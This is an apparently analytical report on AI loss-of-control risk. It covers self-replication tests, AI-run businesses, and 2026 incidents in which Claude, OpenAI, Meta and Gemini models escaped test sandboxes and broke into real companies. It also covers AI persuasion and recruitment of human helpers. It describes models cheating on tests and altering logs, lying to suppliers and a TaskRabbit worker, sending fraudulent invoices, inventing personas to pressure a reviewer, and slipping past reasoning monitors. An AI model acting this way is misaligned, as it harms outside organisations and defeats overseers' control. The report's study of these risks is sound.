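RepliBench scored each ability separately. Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, instead used a single prompt to tell an agent to break into a second machine, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Their published success rates leave out runs in which the agent refused, but the last column of the table counts those runs as failures.

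| Model | Success when the model tried | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

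The middle column is the better guide to what a misaligned AI could do, because such an AI would have no reason to refuse its own plan. These results go out of date quickly. In that column, Anthropic's models went from 16 to 81 percent in three months, and developers have since released stronger models.

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen instead, because their own files stay on their developers' servers. The test therefore shows that Claude could set up another AI and pass on written instructions, but not that it could get its own files out of Anthropic. A misaligned Claude might gain less from spreading a model that didn't share its aims than from copying itself.

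In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. A single demonstration doesn't give a success rate. In the main test, Air and colleagues had copies of the larger Qwen model continue by themselves, and only 2 of 32 runs (6 percent) produced a working copy.

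An AI keeps spreading only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working copy before somebody shuts it down. If 33 percent of attempts succeed, a copy needs a little over three attempts. If 6 percent succeed, it needs about 17. Each step of the demonstration took less than an hour, so three attempts might take an afternoon, which gives a security team little time to notice an intruder.

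But Air and colleagues supplied the targets. Each had one deliberate weakness, no further defences and the powerful chips needed to run the model, and nobody tried to remove the agent. An AI on the open internet would have to find such machines, and the owners of expensive chips probably protect them better than the researchers did. The test shows that models can carry out the sequence against an easy target, but it gives little evidence of how many easy targets exist.

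Better hacking ability would increase that number. AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete on its tests has doubled every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. In another assessment, AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A model that anyone can download may therefore soon match Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent, if one hasn't already.

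Developers now have less reason to publish their own test results. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

### A simulated vending machine

An AI that pays for its servers has to make money. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI by having it run businesses, measures how well models can do this in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, stock the machine and deal with refunds, and some suppliers try to cheat it. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model also has to stay coherent for a long time.

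GPT-6 Astra had the highest Vending-Bench score as of September, finishing with $15,515 on average. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Model fees for a simulated year were $810 for Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for Sol, so all three earned many times what they cost to run. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, so they could still do much better.

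Three of these models also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 falsely claimed to have paid lower prices elsewhere, Grok 4.7 made a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Astra never lied and still made the most money, so dishonesty wasn't necessary to do well.

The simulation makes the hardest part of business easy by providing customers, whereas a new company in the real world has to find people who want what it sells. The machine stands on a simulated street, where people buy more or less depending on the price, season and weather.

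### Businesses with real customers

Anthropic's Project Vend is the best example of an AI making money from real customers. In the first phase, in 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price. In the second phase, stronger models ran the business with better tools, such as customer-tracking software, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic found that these changes largely eliminated loss-making weeks, though the AI still ran into legal problems and people could still manipulate it.

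Many of these customers worked for the company that ran the experiment, and the shop was in their own office. The same idea failed with less friendly customers. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's office where the AI started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the AI into giving away its entire stock.

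In April 2026 Andon Labs put an AI called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about four weeks the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed some of this on Mona forgetting its earlier orders.

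The café was still open in November, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café made in sales. In a similar experiment in San Francisco, a shop run by an AI called Luna was also losing money quickly in September.

An escaped AI would be more likely to work online, where it needs no on-site staff. Bottleneck Labs, another start-up, tested this by putting GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of a working phone app, with $350 and instructions to grow the business. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that after 24 hours the app had five more users and no new revenue. The balance had fallen by about $100, and the total loss was $447. The model improved the app but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

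The company then gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that in 72 hours they made nothing, while running them cost about $2,800. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 sent spam to people looking for jobs, one of whom complained publicly. Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours.

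These failures matter because fraud is an obvious source of income for a misaligned AI. Email and payment companies have spent years learning to stop human fraudsters, and some of their defences also work on a clumsy AI. But Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices immediately, so the test doesn't show whether anybody would eventually have paid.

The newest results, from December, are for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each started five online businesses of their own design. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a web host, and that the rules banned approaching strangers by email or phone. All 15 lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models.

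| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did the least. It advertised very little and applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold steadily, mostly permit reports for builders and funeral programmes.

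Fable's revenue covered about 41 percent of its spending. It turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its adverts into sales, compared with about 4 percent for typical human-run businesses. At 4 percent, with everything else unchanged, it would have earned about $1,640 and spent about $1,710, nearly breaking even before the cost of computing. A moderate improvement could therefore matter a lot. People who start a business also rarely make a profit within 77 hours.

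An escaped AI would still have to pay for chips. Each of Fable's businesses took in about $1.80 an hour. If a data-centre chip cost $2 an hour to rent, that revenue wouldn't cover even one, and Fable may well need more. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Air and colleagues' test, runs on a single chip, but nobody has shown that it can sell anything.

### How much people helped

In most of these tests, people supplied the identity the AI used. Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs gave their agents bank accounts and payment cards, so the models never had to get money without a person or company behind them. Some models were also unwilling to pretend. In the December test, Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form and Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms on a business's behalf, though Neon invented birth dates twice. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra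 asked for it 21 times and that Neon did some tasks itself that the others passed to a person.

People also did the physical work. Baristas make Mona's coffee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company's staff would help the AIs running its real vending machines with ordering and restocking, for a fee.

In August, Luna's store dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the staff policy it had written. An AI manager that forgets its own rules can survive if people remind it, but an AI that had to hide for ten months, as in the growth example, would have nobody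 to remind it.

### How far the results apply outside the tests

The replication tests probably overstate what a model could do against a defended company, because the targets were easy. The business tests may understate what a model could earn, because they ran for only days and mostly used models that followed rules against spam or refused to lie. A misaligned AI could ignore those limits. But in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, the models that ignored them earned no more than the others.

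A model may also behave differently because it is in a test. techUK notes AISI's finding that some models can deliberately underperform when a researcher tells them to, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. Cheating can also raise scores, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Tests that require a working copy of the model on another machine or money in a bank account are harder to cheat on, so they are more trustworthy than tests that rely on a model's own report.

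Showing that a model can copy itself doesn't show that it would. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, such as when they had a computer cluster to manage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a scenario in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service that the agent runs. An agent might add copies just to keep the service working, as an engineer would, so replication in such a test isn't good evidence that the agent wants to survive.

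### Which steps models had completed by December 2026

| Step | Strongest test result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Copy an open model to a new machine and start it | 81% success, Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen | Shown on easy targets |
| Have the copy make further copies | Three in a row across three continents | Shown once on easy targets |
| Copy a closed model's own files out of its developer | Parts tested separately in RepliBench | Not shown from start to finish |
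| Rent servers without a person's identity | Cryptocurrency purchases in a replica market | Shown only in simulation |
| Keep copies running while people hunt for them | None of the full replication or business tests included this | Not shown |
| Earn more than the computing costs | Large simulated profits, and real losses in new online businesses | Not shown without substantial help |

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) tested server rental by software agents on copies of the Bitcoin network and a server market. The agents are designed to earn money by sharing files. After a person starts the first one, they are meant to survive and grow by buying servers with Bitcoin. They follow economic settings inherited from the agents that created them, so buying servers may not require a very capable AI. But the copied market had no investigators or suspicious sellers,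 and the agents didn't have to persuade real customers to pay.

The missing steps mostly matter for an AI that pays for its computing power. An AI that could keep stealing computing power wouldn't need a profitable business, a bank account or a legal identity. The losses at the café and the online shops are therefore reassuring only as long as the owners of powerful chips can keep intruders out or find them within hours. Nobody has published a test in which one model has to copy its own files out, find defended machines and stay on them for months while a security team looks for it.

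## Cases in which AI entered systems it was not given

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real companies during hacking tests that developers ran to measure the models' abilities. None of the outside companies had given these models an account. However, no published test has set a model against a security team over a period of months.

### The four Claude incidents

Anthropic measures hacking ability with exercises in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In four incidents between January and July 2026, Claude models left the exercise and entered real systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The testers had given the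 models access to some practice machines and, by accident, to the internet, but the models gained access to the real systems on their own.

| Model | What it entered | Known harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside organisation's machine, as administrator | Collected passwords, changed settings, read one person's details | It used up its budget |
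| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Internal research model | One company's application | Downloaded files and left a remote-control program | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed | It ran out of time |

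Mythos 5's software could have done much more harm. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software in isolation to inspect it, and the public registry removed the software within an hour.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents within a day. Anthropic had by then reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

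In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after a series of experiments on the records. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had said so about only 1 percent during the run.

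The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when the researchers told it outright that the system was live on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time when it was the latest message, but 40 percent of the time after the model had taken three more steps, so such reminders are a poor substitute for removing the model's access.

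Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. It found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no aim beyond the exercise. This misalignment is milder than that of an AI with its own plan, because the testers had chosen the goal and would have objected only to how the models pursued it. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but its second verdict is easier to believe because it was harsher than the first. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

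The other three models behaved differently from Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted that nobody had. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so was broken. The research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

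Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it now says it was a mistake to leave a set of extra exercises out of Mythos 5's training. Some of them rewarded the model for giving up when a task was impossible. Anthropic had trained a version with these exercises but released one without them, partly because its staff found the released version more usable.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the largest incident, OpenAI's models gained internet access they had not been given. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking tasks, using isolated machines that could reach only an internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes in that service in May, during training. They also used flaws in the service to reach the internet.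 Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, but by 8 July the agents had resumed exchanging notes and regained internet access.

Over the next few days the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and some private data. Later they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release.

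Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were involved. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. One OpenAI team had seen the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage didn't understand what they meant. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

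OpenAI found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

Unlike the Claude models, these agents tried to hide what they had done. Greenblatt reports that they worked on disguising evidence of cheating and tried to alter logs, though they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Some refused to take part in the attack once they saw what the others were doing.

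Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account for the first notes in May and most of the intrusion into its research cluster, the parts that reflect worst on the company.

### Computing power and money

OpenAI's agents also took computing power that nobody had given them. They pooled the resources of test runs that were meant to be separate, and took over part of a customer's application on another cloud service to use as a base for later attacks. OpenAI (2026) adds that they used accounts on four other services, including one to relay traffic and one to store data. In OpenAI's summaries, the agents never used these resources to run a copy of a model. They used the extra machines to work on the test,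 so they completed the step of obtaining computing power without trying to become independent.

The agents had less success with money. During its run, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one, but failed. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number. Anthropic also describes a training exercise in which Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a coworker's credit card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. The exercise was a simulation, so nobody lost money. But the same reasoning led Mythos 5 to attack real systems, because it couldn't reliably tell them from simulated ones.

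### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its Muse Spark models had broken into another company's systems. The software developer Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report that the model changed the company's internal systems. Meta didn't name the company or say much else, so the public evidence is too thin to judge how serious the damage was or whether the model had identified its target as real. Meta promised a full account after its investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

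Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular ran. According to the report, Google has confirmed this.

Together, the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases affected at least eight outside organisations. All three developers relied on the same contractor, so these were not eight independent failures of containment. The cases are better evidence about the models, because the developers trained them separately and all three developers' models, once online, attacked companies that had nothing to do with the test.

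### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do at their best. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

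In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. When somebody questioned the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the change. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up.

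Anthropic's finding of no concealment applies only to its four incidents, not to Mythos 5 in general, because the same model hid what it was doing when a person was blocking its progress. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the behaviour came from persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

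AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm. AISI still describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agent.

### How much the cases say about withheld access

The companies these models entered would have learned nothing about their exposure by listing every AI agent they had approved. The Claude models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the earlier calculation, the chance that an AI gets in without being given a login (*a*) is clearly not negligible for an ordinary company.

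Withholding access would have prevented most of these cases if the testers had managed to do it. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's case is the exception because its models broke through a barrier that engineers had built and tested, and did so again after the engineers repaired it.

The incidents are stronger evidence that an AI could find resources somewhere than that it could enter a particular critical system. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 systems, tried to enter several, and got into one. Suppose that one company in a hundred is open to a basic attack. An AI that tries 300 companies then has about a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one, which is enough if it only needs a foothold or some computing power. But to black out a particular region, it would have to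 enter the network of the operator there, and its chance would be 1 percent. None of the reports describes a break-in at a power grid, a payment network or a weapons system.

No model in these cases was trying to gain power, but some behaviour fit instrumental convergence on a small scale. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. They did this for a test score, but an agent with a more ambitious aim would also have found the passwords and access useful.

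The models didn't keep control of anything for long. Hugging Face shut the agents out after a few days, and OpenAI deactivated the internal model and locked away its files. The activity inside OpenAI's systems lasted longest, from May to July with one interruption, because people misread the signs. It also caused an outage, which an AI that was trying to stay would presumably have avoided.

The law firm Lowenstein points out that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents happened in ordinary commercial use. This is reassuring for customers, whose models have more safeguards. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI did not apply all these safeguards to its internal tests, and its agents had started leaving notes for each other earlier, during training.

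### Cases that nobody has found

Only incidents that somebody discovered and chose to disclose can be counted. Most of the known ones came to light because a developer had kept complete records and later reviewed them. A company that never looked would have nothing to report, and the victims can't be relied on to notice. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) has called for federal rules that would require developers to disclose such incidents when they occur during tests. Those rules would make the count more complete, but it would still leave out incidents that developers didn't notice.

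Searching records may work least well on the models that matter most. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Mythos 5 wasn't trying to fool a monitor, and a model that was trying could be harder to catch.

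These tests produced far more break-ins than normal work would, because testers told models to hack, often gave them tasks they couldn't complete, and removed the usual safeguards. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's tests, one run in 12 included an unauthorised action. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted attempts while Anthropic counted successes, and every AISI agent had internet access while most Claude runs may never have found a connection. Neither rate can be used to estimate how often break-ins would happen in a bank or a utility.

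### Whether good security practice is enough

After its own incident, AISI advised organisations that ordinary security practice is still the most effective response, and recommended checking code from outsiders carefully. It also warned that such behaviour could become more common as AI models become more capable and easier to obtain.

Several of the test incidents support this advice. Better passwords would have kept Claude out of some of the systems it entered, and a careful reviewer kept Mythos 5's code out of the software project. These cases suggest that an operator can lower *a* before anyone solves alignment.

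Good security practice offers less protection against the most capable models. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, and a company can't install a patch for a flaw its supplier hasn't discovered. Good practice still helped in that case, because Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and stopped the intrusion before anyone at OpenAI understood it.

Defences that stop most attempts may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying, unless the organisation notices the early failed attempts and responds to them. Two of the organisations that Claude entered hadn't noticed anything even after it succeeded.

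## Evidence on whether people would act for an AI

An AI that can't break into a grid operator's network might get someone who works there to help. The volunteer who turned down Mythos 5's code refused a request of this kind, but an AI can ask many people and may need only one to agree.

### Four ways to gain a human intermediary

| Route | What the person could provide | What the AI needs first |
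|---|---|---|
| Paid work | A pair of hands, or an account in the worker's name | Money and a way to send it |
| Deception | A password, or approval of a payment or a code change | A believable identity and story |
| Persuasion or attachment | A signature, a bank account, long-term loyalty | Time in conversation |
| Threat | Anything the person has authority to do | Something the person fears |

People whom an AI hires or deceives usually don't know what they are helping with, so they may stop when they find out. A persuaded helper could know the whole plan and still register a company, sign its contracts for years and lie to investigators. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. An AI agent that already works for a company may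 need neither, since many users approve its requests out of habit.

### Experiments on persuasion

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did on a 100-point scale. Coaching the debaters with the AI's replies narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

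The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI would therefore be less persuasive in a short email to an engineer than in a long reply. But an AI that is only as persuasive as a champion debater can still talk to thousands of people at once.

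The fourth experiment involved real money. People talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The 14.7 pence gap is better established than the ratio, which is quite uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small and could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

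These effects faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The AI's effect on policy opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points over five to ten months.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday use of a chatbot. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy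 at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote, which could be due to chance on that measure, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The assistant found an opportunity to make the argument in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never encountered it. This explains only part of the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive the argument moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. The covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though its instructions were deliberately restrained.

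Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. I think their result is less reassuring about a misaligned AI looking for helpers, because a company that wants to shift an election has to reach millions of people without annoying them, while an AI that wants an accomplice can pick one person and argue openly. The risk of arguing openly is that the person knows what the AI wants and can tell somebody.

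### Why a donation isn't recruitment

The donation experiment is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be much better than trained humans at getting people to harm their own interests. It doesn't refute the prediction, because participants gave up at most a £1 bonus, and the money went to a respected charity. Someone who gave an AI the password to a dispatch system could lose their job and go to prison. They would also have to stay persuaded after the conversation ended, despite their own doubts and opposition from colleagues and family.

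Beliefs can also change without much change in behaviour. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. Arguing for a theory substantially raised people's belief in it, but had little effect on the mock social media posts they then wrote. A later correction reversed the change in belief, so a person recruited by an AI might change their mind after talking to someone else.

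Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, objects more broadly that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models were as persuasive outside studies, we should see the effects. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument about mass opinion but a weaker one about recruitment, because recruiting one employee wouldn't show up in a poll.

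The experiments measure averages, but recruitment depends on the most willing people. Suppose one user in 100,000 would commit a serious crime for an AI. An experiment with 3,000 people would almost certainly include no such person, while a chatbot with 100 million users would have about 1,000. The AI would still have to find them, and few of them would work for a power company. Nobody knows the actual proportion, and measuring it directly in an experiment would be unethical.

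### People who have worked for AI

The best-known early case is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could get help from people. GPT-4 asked a worker on the gig-work site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model couldn't browse the web, so a researcher carried out its steps on the site, which current agents can do themselves.

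Since February 2026, AI agents have also had a marketplace, RentAHuman, where they can post tasks and pay people to do them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through software connections such as MCP, which people can also use. The median price was $25 per worker.

Some listings asked for things that an AI without an identity lacks. Mehta and Deshkumar counted eight that involved fraud with accounts or credentials, four that asked someone to stand in for another person, and one that sought login codes. Another 12 paid people a median of $10 to check or scout things. Human fraudsters posted at least some of these listings, but an AI could post the same requests.

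Many people were willing to take the work. The 303 listings drew 50,953 applications on a site that advertises itself as a place where AI hires humans. But very little work seems to have followed. Only about 295 of the 12,049 places had been filled, or one for every 173 applications, and 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had never had a worker. One of the researchers did a small task to see what would happen, and the requester neither accepted the application nor paid. An Ars Technica reporter who tried the site also earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

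A later count suggests that people still post most of the tasks. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman, and 531 were already cancelled. Of the 779 that described real tasks, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from only 20 names. The labels are unverified. Three quarters of the 72 were for action in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of the tasks from requesters labelled human. By December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles, but nobody has published a reliable count of jobs that people finished for an AI, and the total could be very small.

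The clearest confirmed cases of people working for an AI are at Andon Labs' businesses. AI Directory reports that Luna, the AI that runs the company's San Francisco shop, found painters through Yelp, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. The company says Luna didn't tell the applicants that it was an AI. According to Fortune (2026), the AI running the company's café screened CVs, held interviews and made offers on its own when it needed a barista.

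These employees show that people will take ordinary jobs under an AI manager. But Fortune reports that the shop's workers are legally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. An AI in hiding couldn't offer those terms unless a person had already set up a company for it. It might also recruit badly. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written summary for the organisation's incident monitor, describes Luna trying to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

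### Attachment to AI models

Some people already campaign on behalf of particular models. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, many describing the old model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired it again in February 2026 despite another campaign, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

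The first campaign led a company to reverse its decision to withdraw a model, and there is no sign that the model planned it. A misaligned AI that wanted to avoid replacement could benefit from the same loyalty, and could encourage it. Loyal users would make the AI harder to switch off, as other kinds of dependence do, and they need not carry out tasks for it, break any law or keep any secret. The second campaign's failure suggests that a determined developer can still withdraw a model, at least when few users are attached to it.

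A small share of a chatbot's users can still be many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Most would presumably never do anything harmful for it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes users who went further, posting manifestos for AI personas and spreading prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other models. It is hard to tell how much of this behavior came from the AI rather than the users, since chatbots tend to go along with whatever their users seem to want.

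At least one person emotionally attached to a chatbot has committed a serious crime. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. A British court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. The chatbot had encouraged him when he described his plan, but the plan was his, and he was seriously mentally ill. The case shows that someone can take extreme action with a chatbot's approval, but not that an AI could choose a target and steer someone towards it.

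### Deception and threats

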